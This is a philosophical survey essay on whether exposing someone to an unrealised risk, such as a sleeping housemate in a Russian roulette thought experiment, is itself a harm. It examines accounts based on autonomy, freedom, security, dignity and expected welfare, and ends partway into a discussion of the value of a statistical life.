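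Oberdiek describes the loss of autonomy as a narrowing of a person's "open future", and cites an essay by Feinberg on the child's right to such a future. This suggests the reply that an adult can wrong a baby, who can't yet choose a career or a religion, by making sure that some of those choices never arise. A patient who will come out of her coma also has choices ahead of her. The reply seems to explain well what is wrong with, say, denying a child any schooling. It works less well for pure risk because, as Bowen points out, a baby who survives still has the opportunity to live an autonomous life. It also doesn't apply to a patient who will never regain the ability to choose.

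Oberdiek could instead accept that the argument covers only people who can direct their own lives. Risking an adult's life would be wrong partly because it narrows the adult's options, and risking a baby's life would be wrong for some other reason. This position is consistent, but the other reason is presumably that the baby might have died. That applies to adults too, so it is hard to see why we need the lost options to explain the adult's case. Bowen also finds it implausible that the same exposure would harm an adult but not a baby.

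### Autonomy without a range of options

The discussion so far has granted Oberdiek Raz's condition, but some philosophers reject it and think that whether a choice is autonomous depends only on how the person came to make it. As an example, Bowen builds a view from the work of the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti. Olsaretti holds that a choice is not voluntary if someone made it *because* there was no acceptable alternative, and that autonomy is the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and decide which to act on. On Bowen's combined account, a choice is autonomous if it fits with what the person, on reflection, wants to want, and if neither the choice nor that reflective desire exists because there was no acceptable alternative.

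On Olsaretti's account, Chooser's autonomy is intact in Two Doors. She thinks both doors are open and goes through A because she prefers what is behind it, so the lock on B plays no part in her decision. A shortage of options can undermine autonomy only by affecting why people choose as they do. A danger that nobody notices has no such effect, so if Olsaretti is right, pure risk does not undermine autonomy.

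Bowen doesn't say which view is correct, but notes that examples in the style of Harry Frankfurt count against Raz's view. In a typical example, a woman votes as she meant to, not knowing that someone is ready to interfere with her brain if she starts to change her mind. She could not have voted any other way, but the interferer does nothing and the vote seems to be entirely her own.

I think most defenders of Raz would agree that Oberdiek's best reply is to say Olsaretti and Raz are describing different things. The vote may be autonomous, just as Locke's man stays in the room voluntarily, but Raz is concerned with autonomous *lives*. A woman might live contentedly in one valley until she dies, never learning that guards at the pass would have stopped her from leaving. Each of her choices may have been her own, yet she seems to have had less say over her life than she thought.

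That is a reasonable defence of Raz, but it makes Roulette harder for Oberdiek to explain. If what matters is whether someone has had enough options over a life, the valley is a serious restriction, but a second of unnoticed danger is not. Target could choose among just as many careers, friends and places to live after the round as before it.

### Ferretti on overall freedom

Ferretti (2016), in *Risk imposition and freedom*, keeps the idea that risk reduces people's opportunities but does not rely on Raz's notion of autonomy. Ferretti argues that imposing a risk on people diminishes their overall freedom, meaning the range of actions they could perform unimpeded. Maheshwari and Nyholm explain that this freedom is measured by sets of "compossible" options, meaning options a person could take together. Someone who can afford a holiday or a new roof, but not both, has each option but not the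 set that contains both. A hidden trap on the way to the station removes every set of actions that includes stepping on that spot and then catching the train.

Because this claim is about external obstacles, it doesn't depend on how people arrive at their choices, so Olsaretti's account of autonomy doesn't threaten it. It also seems to do better with infants, since a trap can get in the way of a baby crawling across a room. But Ferretti explains why the loss matters in broadly Kantian terms, on which respecting others as moral agents means leaving them some freedom. A baby is not yet a moral agent, and a person in an irreversible coma no longer is. Bowen therefore thinks that Ferretti's account has much the same problems as Oberdiek's, although Ferretti's does not directly answer whether risk harms.

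Whether it covers the sleeper and the sponge depends on how we measure freedom. Maheshwari and Nyholm take Ferretti to be concerned with *actual* interference. In that case Shooter did not reduce Target's freedom, because an empty chamber impedes nothing, and neither does a sponge that never causes bleeding. We could instead weight each set of actions by how likely the person is to be able to carry it out. During the round, everything Target might do the next day became one-sixth less likely to be possible. The sponge also makes all the patient's plans less likely to succeed, though it singles out none of them. This version answers Sebok's complaint, which Oberdiek's trap could not. But Target's plans became less likely to succeed only in the sense that she might have died, so using the weighted measure means assuming that a chance of losing one's freedom is already a loss of it. Anyone who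 doubts that a chance of harm is a harm will also doubt this assumption.

Maheshwari and Nyholm make a different objection, that Ferretti leaves out the person who imposes the risk. They think Oberdiek did better here. Towards the end of the 2012 article, Oberdiek writes that to impose a risk is to claim authority over someone else's life and over the options that make up that person's autonomy. This describes Shooter well, since she treated Target's survival as hers to gamble with, and it would describe her equally well if Target had been a baby or in a coma. But people can claim an authority they don't have without taking anything from the person they claim it over. Oberdiek's claim explains how Shooter wronged Target more convincingly than the loss of options does, but it doesn't identify anything that made Target worse off.

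## Risk as a loss of security

Target woke up unhurt after the game because the revolver's cylinder happened to stop in the right place, whereas on most nights nobody in the house would point a revolver at her. Some philosophers think she was worse off that night simply because her safety depended on luck, which left her safe but not secure.

People care a good deal about security in ordinary life. *Being Sure and Living Well* (Daemen, 2022) starts with a worker on a permanent contract, whom most of us consider better off than a temporary worker, mainly because the permanent job is more secure. Daemen also quotes John Stuart Mill, who called security "the most vital of all interests". Mill thought that if anyone stronger than us could take away what we had at any moment, nothing beyond the pleasure of the moment would be worth much to us.

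But temporary workers usually know that their jobs are insecure, so they worry and put off buying a house. To find out whether insecurity is bad apart from these effects, we need a case in which the person doesn't know about it.

### Being secure and feeling secure

*The Contribution of Security to Well-Being* (Herington 2019) describes three women, Ava, Bao and Carol, who have led equivalent lives up to their thirtieth birthdays, when each has a heart scan. Ava has a defect with a 30 per cent chance of killing her each year, and her doctors tell her so. Bao has the same defect, but the lab mixes up the results and tells her she is healthy. Carol is healthy and knows it. For the next ten years the three make the same choices and have the same successes and failures, and on their fortieth birthdays they all die in a car accident. The defect never harms Ava or Bao, though each had only about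 a 3 per cent chance of surviving it for ten years.

Herington uses the case to distinguish three things people call security. Fact-relative security is the objective probability that a person will go on enjoying some good, such as her health. Belief-relative security is how probable she thinks this is. Affective security is a feeling of calm assurance. Carol has all three and Ava probably has none, while Bao lacks only the first. The feeling also doesn't always match the belief. People with anxiety disorders may believe they are safe without feeling safe, and an undocumented migrant on medication may feel calm while knowing he could lose everything.

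Merely escaping harm is different again. Even Ava did that, since her heart never failed. Target was in Bao's position, but only for about a second. She lacked only fact-relative security, since she escaped harm, felt no fear, and had no reason to doubt that she was safe.

Daemen holds that a person is fully secure only when he is safe, believes he is safe and is not afraid. This fits ordinary usage, since we would hesitate to say that a man has complete job security if he lies awake worrying about a job he is in fact certain to keep. On this definition neither Bao nor Target was fully secure, but that does not show that the missing part made either of them worse off.

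### Lazar on depending on luck

Seth Lazar (2015) argues in *Risky Killing and the Ethics of War* that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the victim would be innocent. He offers this as an explanation of why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) applies the same idea to Allie, a demolition worker who blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she had good reason to think the building was empty and put the chance that someone was inside at 0.01. In the other, she could hear a voice that might have been a television and put the chance at 0.8. Lazar thinks Allie wrongs Bruce more gravely in the second version, partly because she shows him more disrespect and partly because she does more to undermine his security.

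The argument relies on the idea that people lose something when they are exposed to a risk, whether or not they survive. It isn't an argument about pure risk, because Bruce dies in both versions. But Lazar also imagines that Allie exposes Charlie to the same risk as Bruce, and that Charlie miraculously lives. Allie has then damaged the security of both men, though she has violated only Bruce's right to life.

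Lazar's notion of security comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who points out that some goods depend on more than what actually happens. If your friend would drop you as soon as you lost your money, he isn't really your friend, even if you stay rich. Lazar thinks security works the same way. To be secure, people must avoid wrongful harm both in what actually happens and in the relevant situations where they don't get lucky. Target was not secure, because she would have died if the cylinder had stopped one chamber further round.

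Lazar gives three reasons for valuing security. First, it brings peace of mind and the ability to plan, which Lazar calls contingent benefits. Target kept both, so they can't be what she lost. Second, the more people depend on luck, the less control they have over their lives, and the less autonomous they are. Third, people are secure largely because others are reliably disposed not to threaten them, to protect them, and to compensate them if protection fails. Lazar thinks being the object of such concern makes us better off in itself, even if we never need to draw on it. A sleeper might lose both control and this concern without noticing.

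The appeal to control has the same trouble with babies and comatose people as Oberdiek's view. Daemen notes that we can be secure of things we don't control, such as good weather at the weekend. It is also doubtful that Target had the relevant control on an ordinary night, since whenever she is asleep, her survival depends on Shooter staying out of her room. The game made her survival depend on the gun's cylinder instead, which made it less likely but hardly reduced her control over it. Perhaps the quiet nights reflect her choice of housemate, but a baby doesn't choose its household.

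Bowen doubts that other people's dispositions, including their concern for us, affect our well-being unless we have valuable relationships with them. Housemates may have such a relationship, so Target could be an exception. Even so, suppose Shooter was just as willing to play on Monday but couldn't find the revolver until Tuesday. Target's housemate already cared nothing for Target's life on Monday. If that lack of concern is what made Target worse off, the round on Tuesday did not make her any worse off.

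Lazar considers whether to measure the damage to Bruce's security by Allie's underlying disposition or only by the risk she accepts in acting. He prefers the second measure but is open to either. The second makes the damage depend on the act, but security was supposed to consist in how other people are disposed towards us, and Shooter's disposition may have been no worse after she pulled the trigger than before.

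Lazar also tentatively suggests that what counts is the probability that Allie would kill *some* innocent person. If she knows that Bruce is one of ten people equally likely to be the one in the building, her chance of killing him in particular is 0.08 rather than 0.8. Lazar thinks that she wrongs him just as much, and would judge the damage to his security in the same way. This seems plausible as a verdict on Allie, but much less plausible as a measure of what Bruce lost, because his own risk of being killed is nine-tenths lower.

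### Danger from nature

Lazar defines security as the robust avoidance of *wrongful* harm, so Bao's heart defect doesn't make her insecure in this sense. Suppose two sleepers each have a one-in-six chance of dying that night. One is Target, and the other is a man lying under a beam with rot that nobody could have known about. On Lazar's definition, only Target loses security. Yet the man depends on luck as much as she does and has no more control over whether he lives. If losing control is what makes insecurity bad, he should count as insecure too. Of Lazar's arguments, only the one about other people's concern gives a reason to leave him out, and it has the least to do with danger.

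Bowen finds the difference between the two sleepers strange. Nature can harm people just as other people can, so if the risk of injury is itself a harm, it should be one whether it comes from nature or from a person. A defender of Lazar could answer that being at another person's mercy is a special evil, which wind and rot can't cause. Many people feel this. But that evil concerns how people relate to one another, so it belongs with the claim that imposing a risk is disrespectful.

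Herington keeps wrongdoers out of the case so that they don't distract us from asking whether Bao's life was as good as Carol's. He admits that many of us would choose Carol's, even knowing that we would live through the same experiences either way. For someone choosing at thirty, this is obviously the right choice, because Bao will probably die within a few years. It is harder to say which life was better once both are over.

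We can test this by supposing that Bao also enjoyed an afternoon's swimming that Carol missed. Bao's life then seems very slightly better than Carol's. If security were an important good in itself, Bao would have lost far more of it over ten years than one pleasant afternoon could make up for. Someone could consistently disagree, but they would have to say that Bao was seriously unfortunate throughout a decade in which nothing went wrong with her heart.

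Pettit's point about friendship doesn't help Bao either. Herington distinguishes security, which concerns how the future is likely to go from here, from robustness, which concerns what would happen if things were different now. A very rich man may have companions who would desert him if he were poor. Since he is very unlikely to become poor, their care for him is secure but not robust. He lacks real friendship, and a lower risk of bankruptcy wouldn't give it to him. Pettit's examples therefore don't show that a high probability of keeping a good is valuable in itself.

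### Planning on being alive

John (2011), in *Security, Knowledge and Well-being*, gives a different reason for thinking that Bao was worse off. John denies that security matters only as freedom from fear, and draws on reliabilism, a family of theories in epistemology on which the standing of a belief depends on how reliably it was formed, whether or not the believer can tell. Plans, for John, also depend on facts the planner may not know about. Herington reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

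1. People who lack the capacity to make reasonable plans are worse off.
2. A plan is reasonable only if the beliefs it takes for granted are likely to be true.
3. Every plan takes for granted that the planner will go on meeting her vital needs, meaning whatever she must have to function normally in a physical sense.
4. Someone whose vital needs are at grave risk can't reasonably take this for granted, whether or not she knows about the risk.
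5. So she is worse off.

The third step starts from the fact that people don't work out every detail of a plan in advance. A lecturer who means to mark exams this afternoon assumes that she will be able to collect them from the office. She also assumes, without thinking about it, that she will be alive.

Herington replies that actual safety is neither sufficient nor necessary for the good of planning. To show that it isn't sufficient, Herington introduces Dina, who is healthy but believes, against a good deal of evidence, that she has Ava's defect. Like Ava, she makes only short, cursory plans and never achieves much. On John's view, Dina has a capacity that Ava lacks, but it does her no good because she has to plan according to her beliefs.

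To show that actual safety isn't necessary, Herington considers three accounts of why planning might be good in itself. It may help people understand their own actions. It may be part of achieving something rather than just getting it, as when someone builds a business worth a million dollars instead of inheriting the money. Or it may connect the earlier and later parts of a person's life, so that she governs it as a whole. On each account, the plans have to be coherent and the planner has to believe she can carry them out, but that belief doesn't have to be well founded, so Bao can spend ten years writing a history of her town just as Carol can.

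John might press the comparison with knowledge and argue that a lucky success may not quite be an achievement, just as a lucky guess isn't knowledge even when it is right. This is true of an archer who shuts her eyes and hits the target. But Bao was lucky to stay alive, which is different from being lucky in how the book turned out, and nobody thinks less of a novel because its author happened to survive an epidemic while writing it.

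The argument fits Roulette even less well. Target made no plans while Shooter was in the room. She had made her existing plans on the assumption that she would wake up, and even during the round the chance of that was five in six, which is "likely" by most standards (though Herington reads John as requiring something close to certainty). Bowen adds that John's account leaves out babies, who don't plan.

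Herington concludes that believing oneself safe can be good for a person because planning requires that belief, and that feeling safe can be good because most accounts of well-being include pleasant states of mind. On this view, actual safety is valuable only as a means to other goods. This seems to be a change of mind, since Mintz-Woo (2018), in *Security and Distribution, or Should You Care about Merely Possible Losses?*, criticises Herington for claiming that being at risk of losing basic goods, "subjectively or objectively", is enough to lower a person's well-being.

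The later view has the awkward consequence that the lab, as things turned out, did Bao a favour, because her ignorance protected her from the harm that Ava suffered. A false sense of security often stops people from protecting themselves, so it may seem perverse to treat it as a benefit. Herington answers that calm can be good for someone now and still leave her worse off later. On this view, it is best to have accurate beliefs about danger and no fear of it. Bao was calm but lacked accurate beliefs, and by chance she was never worse off for it.

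### Insecurity as a disadvantage

In *Disadvantage*, Wolff and de-Shalit (2007) aim to help governments identify the people who are worst off. They begin from what the economist Amartya Sen calls functionings, the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished or having shelter, and argue that we should also ask how secure these are. One of their examples, taken from Sen, is the honey gatherers of the Sundarbans, a forest on the southern edge of Bangladesh and West Bengal, where tigers kill fifty or more of them every year. Wolff and de-Shalit say the risk from tigers is the gatherers' special disadvantage, since without it nothing would distinguish them from perhaps hundreds of millions of others who are equally poor.

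Wolff and de-Shalit picture a person's situation as a bar chart. The height of each bar shows how well she is doing in some respect, and its width shows how likely she is to be able to stay at that level. A tenured professor has a very wide bar for employment and a casual labourer a thin one. They do not multiply height by width, because the result could be the same for someone with a high, insecure income and someone with a lower, safer one. They leave open whether either of these two people is better off. They count only risks that people run involuntarily.

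Target's risk was involuntary, but she didn't know about it. Wolff and de-Shalit extend their view to people like her. They describe Bedouin villagers in the Negev whose wells were contaminated by sewage and chemical waste, and whose children had to use a dangerous road to avoid the waste. They call the villagers disadvantaged "regardless of whether or not they were aware of the risks". Yet most of what they list as bad about insecurity requires awareness. People worry, take costly precautions, insure themselves, put off marriage or children, and in extreme cases stop planning altogether. If someone doesn't know about a risk, the only bad thing left is the insecurity itself.

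Their examples don't show that this remainder is bad by itself. The honey gatherers know about the tigers. The villagers' water might make them ill whether or not they know what is in it, but illness is an outcome harm.

The claim is easier to accept as advice to governments, which have to decide whom to help before they know how things will turn out. A man about to walk into a forest full of tigers has a strong claim to protection, even if he has never heard of the tigers and would have come back unhurt without it. Herington can agree, since the man's prospects are terrible before he goes in. But once he is home with the honey he collected, still knowing nothing about the tigers, it is hard to say what the government would need to compensate him for.

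## Risk as disrespect

Unlike a tiger that endangers a honey gatherer, Shooter could also insult Target. Many people would say that the insult was the bad part of Roulette, since Target woke up unhurt. Placani uses this idea to argue that some risks are harms. People have an interest in dignity, and anyone who endangers a person in order to injure them sets back that interest before anyone knows whether the injury will follow.

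### From wrong to harm

Someone who acts with the intention of harming another person does so at least partly because the act will harm that person. Placani takes this to be a bad reason, which makes the act wrong unless something else, such as self-defence, justifies it. Because the wrongness comes from the intention, an attack that fails is still wrong.

The next step is that people have a legitimate interest in not becoming targets of harm, which Placani connects with dignity. Dignity requires others to treat a person as having equal moral worth. On this view, a person's relationship to the people around her is as much a part of her life as her body or wealth, so denying her rightful place among them makes her life worse.

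Suppose a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, meaning to kill her, but a car blocks her view and stops her. Placani thinks the mother is worse off than before, because her daughter has made her a target. If Placani is right, the mother has suffered a harm even if she never finds out.

Dignity is not on Feinberg's list of welfare interests, but Placani adds it on the ground that people need it to carry out any plans at all. Perry holds that only a setback to a core interest is a harm, and that the interest in not facing a risk of injury merely derives from the core interest in not being injured. But Perry also counts dignity as a core interest, along with life and health. Placani complains that Perry assumes that risk sets back no core interest, and so assumes the conclusion. This is a fair complaint, though Perry could answer that people can have an interest in dignity without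 losing any of it when they are put at risk in their sleep.

### How narrow the claim is

Placani claims only that some risks are harms. The argument covers risks that one person deliberately imposes on another without consent, where consent includes what a reasonable person would accept. Placani further limits it to people who make a harm more likely because they want it to happen. This excludes people who intend the risk but not the harm, such as Martin, who is organising a drag race and puts obstacles on the course to make it more exciting. He means to make the race more dangerous, but he would be devastated if anyone got hurt.

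This seems to exclude Roulette. Shooter meant to endanger Target, but nothing suggests she wanted Target dead, and she was content when no bullet fired. In this respect she is more like Martin than like the daughter with the gun.

Placani allows that reckless and negligent risks can damage dignity too, but doesn't try to say which of them do. The argument seems easy to extend to Shooter, since someone who gambles with a sleeper's life for fun hardly treats her as an equal. Other cases are harder. A motorist who reads his messages at sixty miles an hour shows other road users some disrespect. Another motorist forgot to get his brakes repaired and sincerely believes that he did. He may respect other people as much as any careful driver does, yet be more dangerous than the first motorist. If risk harms people only through disrespect, he probably harms nobody unless he hits someone.

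The size of the risk also matters less than we might expect. Placani requires a real and non-trivial increase in the chance of harm. But the mother would still be a target if her daughter's gun could not have fired, and Target would still be a plaything if the cartridge were a dud. An assassin who shoots from a mile away, with one chance in a hundred of hitting, shows his victim as much contempt as one who shoots from across the street.

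The size of a risk affects the disrespect mainly in cases of recklessness, where the person imposing the risk doesn't want the harm. Placani leaves these cases open. If Shooter's revolver had had a million chambers, she would have shown Target more regard, because she would have accepted a much smaller chance of killing her for the same amusement.

### Hurd's charge of circularity

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd argued in a 1996 article on negligence that a risk of a wrong cannot itself be a wrong, because, in a passage Placani quotes, "to risk is to risk a wrong". Placani thinks the same objection applies to harm. A risk of harm is always a risk of some particular harm. If that harm could itself be a risk, we would have to ask what it was a risk of, and we would not have identified the danger until we reached something other than a risk.

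Placani answers by distinguishing the harm a risky act does from the harm it threatens. When the daughter takes aim, the threatened harm is her mother's death, but she has already harmed her mother's dignity. We can define death without mentioning risk or dignity, so the account is not circular.

This is a good answer, but it works because Placani has named a loss other than the danger itself. The view that *every* risk of harm is a harm is harder to defend. Suppose Shooter first tosses a coin to decide whether to play. While the coin is in the air, Target faces a risk of being put at risk. If the risk from the game would harm her, then the risk from the coin toss is a risk of harm and so harms her too, as does anything that made Shooter likely to toss the coin. Nobody would believe in all these harms, although the reasoning isn't circular.

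Placani also calls the earlier harm a "seed-harm", from which the later one may grow, and uses the comparison to argue that we should not add the two together if the victim is hurt. The comparison fits badly with the answer to Hurd, which works only if the two harms are different in kind. An insult to the mother's dignity would not turn into her death the way a seed turns into a plant.

### Bowen's objections

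Bowen thinks that explaining the moral importance of imposing risk by appeal to disrespect gets the explanation backwards. People owe it to one another not to impose certain risks, and an act that breaches this duty is disrespectful for that reason. Similarly, pushing in front of someone in a queue is rude because that person was entitled to go first, and walking up to the counter is not rude when there is no queue.

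Placani could say that the disrespect depends on a different duty, the duty not to kill. Taking aim at someone is disrespectful because killing her would be wrong, and we can know that killing is wrong without settling whether there is a duty not to endanger people. This seems right for the daughter, who is trying to kill, but it is less clear for Shooter, who isn't. To explain why Shooter's game is disrespectful, we probably have to say that she had a duty not to expose Target to that chance of death.

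Placani starts from the claim that the daughter acted wrongly and infers that she did harm, not the other way round. Bowen's objection therefore doesn't undermine Placani's main claim. It does count against the more ambitious view that imposing a risk matters morally *because* it harms people.

Bowen also objects that Placani, like Lazar, has to treat risks from people differently from risks from nature. A falling tree can harm a man whatever brings it down, but on Placani's view the risk that it will fall can harm him only if a person imposes that risk, because nature can't disrespect anyone.

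This would be a very serious objection if Placani thought that danger itself was the harm, since the man under the rotten beam was in as much danger as Target. But there are harms that only people can do, such as betrayal and slander, and a harm to dignity, if there is one, is presumably another. So the difference between human and natural risks doesn't show that Placani's harm is unreal. It suggests that the victim's misfortune is to have an enemy who acts against him, and that the risk is only the means.

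Bowen's other example is harder for Placani. Suppose a woman shoots at a man who is trying to murder her. If she hits him, she harms him, even though she is justified. But she doesn't disrespect him by defending herself, so if she misses, Placani's view implies that the risk did him no harm. Now suppose a man shoots at an innocent person without justification and misses by the same distance. On Placani's view, the risk does harm the target. Bowen concludes that Placani should have explicitly limited the claim to wrongful risks.

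Placani might accept the limit, but it makes the supposed harm look unlike most others. A guilty man and an innocent man who serve the same prison sentence lose the same years. The innocent man can also complain that he didn't deserve it, but it isn't obvious that this makes his life go any worse. It may just make the sentence unjust. The loss of dignity that Placani describes is present only when the shooter has no justification, as we would expect of a wrong.

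### Whether disrespect makes anyone worse off

The best evidence for Placani's view may come from cases that don't involve risk. Laing's *The harm of humiliation* discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, while other people despise him but treat him politely. It is hard to deny that he is unfortunate, even if he never suffers because of it. Laing likewise thinks people can harm a man by laughing at him when he believes they are laughing with him.

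Laing also finds this puzzling. Breaking a man's leg changes him for the worse, but someone can despise him without his noticing and without changing anything about him, so we need some account of why being despised is bad for him.

An appeal to dignity doesn't obviously provide one. If dignity is the basic worth that people have as human beings, others can ignore it but can't take it away. Laing quotes the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who says that failing to recognise a person's dignity may injure her somehow, "but it cannot injure her dignity, at least not directly." On this view, Target had as much dignity when she woke up as when she went to bed.

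Placani anticipates the problem and suggests that we think of dignity as relational. On this view, it depends on how people treat one another, so they can damage it, much as they can take away someone's social status. But Laing points out that a person's status depends on how others *reliably* regard her, and that a single failure of recognition does not generally remove it. A singer is still a singer after one audience jeers at her. In Roulette, only Shooter failed to treat Target as an equal, for a few seconds, and nobody else heard about it. Her friends thought no less of her, and a court would have taken her side against Shooter. Target could not lose inherent dignity, and she seems to have kept the relational kind too.

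Laing believes that even a single humiliation can harm someone, and suggests that this is because we need connection with other people. Someone who appears ridiculous to another person loses the standing to connect with that person as who she takes herself to be. Perhaps something similar happened between the housemates. Target makes coffee the next morning for someone who was willing to kill her for fun, and their friendship is surely worth less than she thinks. But Shooter may have cared just as little about her the week before, which is also a problem for Lazar's appeal to other people's concern for us. And if Shooter had been a stranger, there would have been no friendship to damage.

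If unnoticed disrespect does lower a person's well-being, then at least some pure risks are harms, and Perry's denial is too sweeping. But the loss would be just as great if the gun could not have fired, and natural risks and justified ones would not involve it. It is also unclear who could suffer this loss. Placani describes dignity as an interest of moral agents and as something people need for any plan of life, yet also says that someone who shoots at a woman in a coma disrespects her inherent worth. If she will never wake up, she has no plans for the disrespect to spoil. Her worth as a human being explains well enough why nobody may shoot at her, but not how a bullet that missed made her life worse.

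The alternative is that disrespect wrongs people without making them worse off. Placani could still call it a harm, because Feinberg also uses "harm" in a second sense, in which harming someone means much the same as wronging them. But Perry and Bowen have little reason to deny that disrespect is a harm in that sense. Bowen thinks that people in Target's position would feel wronged.

If "harm" only means "wrong" here, it can't explain what philosophers wanted a harm to explain. Rowe observes that if a risk of harm were itself a harm, we would have an additional reason to avoid imposing it. A harm that consists in the wrong adds no such reason. We also can't explain why Target's right against Shooter is so weighty by how much its violation harmed her if the harm is just that Shooter violated it.

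Even if rights exist to protect people's interests, it doesn't follow from this alone that every violation damages an interest, or that disrespect must lower well-being. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* argues that harmless wrongs are a problem for interest-based theories only if we accept a significant claim about how interests and wrongs are related. A rule that protects people's lives can forbid shooting at them even if some of the shots that break the rule damage nobody's interests.

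The second answer also fits the mother's case better. If she learned ten years later what her daughter had tried to do, she would have good reason to be appalled and to demand an explanation, but much less reason to think the ten years had gone worse for her than she had thought.

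## Risk as a present cost: expected welfare, insurance and willingness to pay

If Shooter's revolver had a million chambers, Target would be in far less danger, and any harm from that danger should be far smaller too. A lost option or an insult doesn't shrink in proportion to the odds. But economists and insurers routinely put a figure on a risk before anyone knows the outcome, and that figure rises and falls with the chance of a bad one. If it measures something the exposed person has already lost, exposure is a present cost. The figure could represent a fall in Target's prospects, what someone would charge to take over the risk, or what she would pay to be rid of it.

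### Worse prospects

A probability *p* of losing something worth *h* makes a person's prospects worse by *p* × *h*. Suppose Target has sixty equally good years ahead of her. While the revolver points at her, she has a one-in-six chance of losing them all, so her expected future is ten years shorter. On the expected-welfare view, having worse prospects is one way of being worse off, so Target is worse off until the hammer falls.

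This view handles cases that the earlier ones handled badly. A baby and a man asleep under a rotten beam both have prospects that a risk can worsen, so the loss requires neither a desire for safety nor a wrongdoer. The size of the loss also depends on how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. A trap that would kill a walker worsens her prospects more than one that would take off her leg. If the gun had a million chambers, Target would lose about half an hour of expected life.

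But Target was going to get either sixty years or none, never fifty, and she got sixty. Adler's *Risk, Death, and Time*, a comment on a 2001 article by the American judge Stephen Williams, relies on the standard calculation of expected benefit, which weights a person's welfare in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds the results. The total guides her choice, but it needn't equal her welfare in any of the outcomes.

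We could try to count the ten lost years as something Target loses even if she survives. Surviving would then leave her with the equivalent of fifty years. But she has only a five-in-six chance of surviving, so her prospects are worth about forty-two years, and she has lost eighteen years instead of ten. If we count that larger loss, surviving leaves her with forty-two years and her prospects fall to thirty-five. The figures stop falling only when surviving the round is worth nothing, which makes it as bad as dying. The same thing happens with any risk of death, however small, though it takes more steps.

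A defender can prevent this by measuring prospects only in ordinary goods, such as years of life, and leaving the loss of prospects out of the calculation. That restriction is reasonable, but the calculation then gives no support to the claim that a survivor has lost anything, so the defender needs a separate argument for that claim.

Adler's comment also contains a case that makes such an argument harder to find. Eric needs to cross a lake. The bridge is so worn that it will collapse under him, but it looks sound and other people are walking on it, so hiring an engineer would be silly. Crossing is his best choice on the information he has. Yet a bystander who knew about the bridge and cared about Eric would break off a profitable deal and run to stop him. The bystander would be trying to protect Eric's actual life, and Eric's good prospects would not be reassuring. Adler concludes that we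 must distinguish whether a choice is rational, given the chooser's welfare, from how it affects that welfare.

One could reply that we should judge prospects by the best evidence available, and that on the bystander's evidence Eric's prospects were terrible. This reply handles the bridge case but creates a problem in Roulette, because anyone who could see which chamber was next would have known that Target's prospects were excellent. The more evidence we allow, the closer expected welfare comes to actual welfare, and the less a pure risk can lower expected welfare.

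*Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (Adler 2025) draws a further distinction that helps explain the appeal of the expected-welfare view. If two actions differ only in that one gives somebody a higher chance of dying early, that is normally a good reason to choose the other. So risk matters when we assess actions, but it is a separate question whether it also matters when we assess how well someone's whole life went, alongside how long she lived and what happened to her. The figure of ten years is what Shooter ought to consider before she picks up the gun, even if Target loses nothing by surviving.

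Ordinary speech gives the view some support, since nobody watching the round would say that Target was doing fine, and we might say that a patient with a suspicious lump is in a bad way. But when we call someone badly off because of her prospects, we seem to be making a forecast, which we withdraw if it turns out to be wrong. If the lump turns out to be harmless, we say that the patient was all right the whole time, apart from the worry, whereas we don't say of someone whose headache has gone that she never had one.

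The expected-welfare view also implies that a risk of death can benefit someone whose future would be bad. Adler argues that a longer life is not always a better one, since the extra time might contain nothing but severe pain. Suppose Target, without knowing it, had a future like that. A chance of dying in her sleep would then improve her prospects, and on this view Shooter's round would have done her good. That may be correct about her welfare, but Shooter, who knew nothing about her future, would have behaved just as badly. A fall in Target's prospects therefore can't be the general explanation of why such games are wrong.

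### What an insurer would charge

A lottery ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $5,000 is worth about $5 before the draw. If a thief takes it then, the owner has lost something even if the number doesn't come up, because she could still have sold it. A risk of loss is similar, but its value is negative. Someone with a one-in-six chance of losing $600 would have to pay about $100 for another person to take over the risk, so he seems to be $100 poorer for as long as he has it.

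This is plausible for property. Suppose a man stores dynamite next to his neighbour's house for a month and then takes it away. If she sells the house during that month to a buyer who knows about the dynamite, she gets less for it. If she renews her insurance and the company knows, she pays more. In both cases she loses money through the sale or the premium, so the risk is no longer pure. These losses are like the lock that Target would have bought if Shooter had confessed. If the neighbour neither sells nor insures, and never hears about the dynamite, at the end of the month she has the same house, worth the same amount.

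Suppose 600 people each have a one-in-six chance of losing $600, and an insurer charges each of them $100. It collects $60,000. About a hundred of them suffer the loss, so it pays out about $60,000. (A real insurer would charge more, to cover its costs and make a profit.) The premiums all go to people who suffered an outcome harm, which leaves nothing to pay anyone for having been exposed to the risk.

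Among the people in this group who lost nothing, those who didn't buy insurance are $100 better off than those who did, though they may have been foolish not to buy it. If exposure to the risk had itself cost them $100, both groups would have been equally well off, since the insured paid $100 to get rid of the risk and the uninsured kept it.

A case of Finkelstein's, which Adler quotes, seems to give more support to the idea that a risk can make someone worse off even if it never leads to injury. An airline neglects its planes, and an engine fails during a flight. The plane lands safely on its other engine, and a passenger learns about the failure only after she gets off. Finkelstein finds it plausible that this passenger is worse off than people who flew on sound planes.

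The passenger does seem to have lost something, because the airline overcharged her. She paid for a seat on a properly maintained plane and didn't get one, and she would have wanted a discount if she had known. A stowaway on the same plane would be in the same danger but would have paid nothing. It is much less obvious that he is worse off than a stowaway on a plane with two working engines. The passenger's case may therefore be convincing largely because she paid for her ticket.

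Insurance is an even worse model for Roulette, because nobody can take over a risk of death. Life insurance would pay Target's family, but she would still die if the gun fired. The owner of the lottery ticket loses by the theft because she could have sold the ticket, whereas Target could not have sold her safety to anyone, even though it was worth more to her than any ticket.

### What people would pay

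Economists who study risks of death ask how much people would pay to be rid of a risk, or how much they would accept to bear it. This method doesn't require anyone else to take the risk over. On the third version of the present-cost view, the sum people would pay or accept is the harm of exposure.

The method comes from the economists Thomas Schelling (1968) and Ezra Mishan (1971), and W. Kip Viscusi later refined and popularised it. Suppose a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, and each would pay $10 to avoid it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. Dividing one person's $10 by the one-in-a-million probability gives the same result. The figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, so nobody in the group need be willing to die for $10 million. Researchers estimate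 it from questionnaires or from market data, such as the extra pay people get for dangerous jobs.

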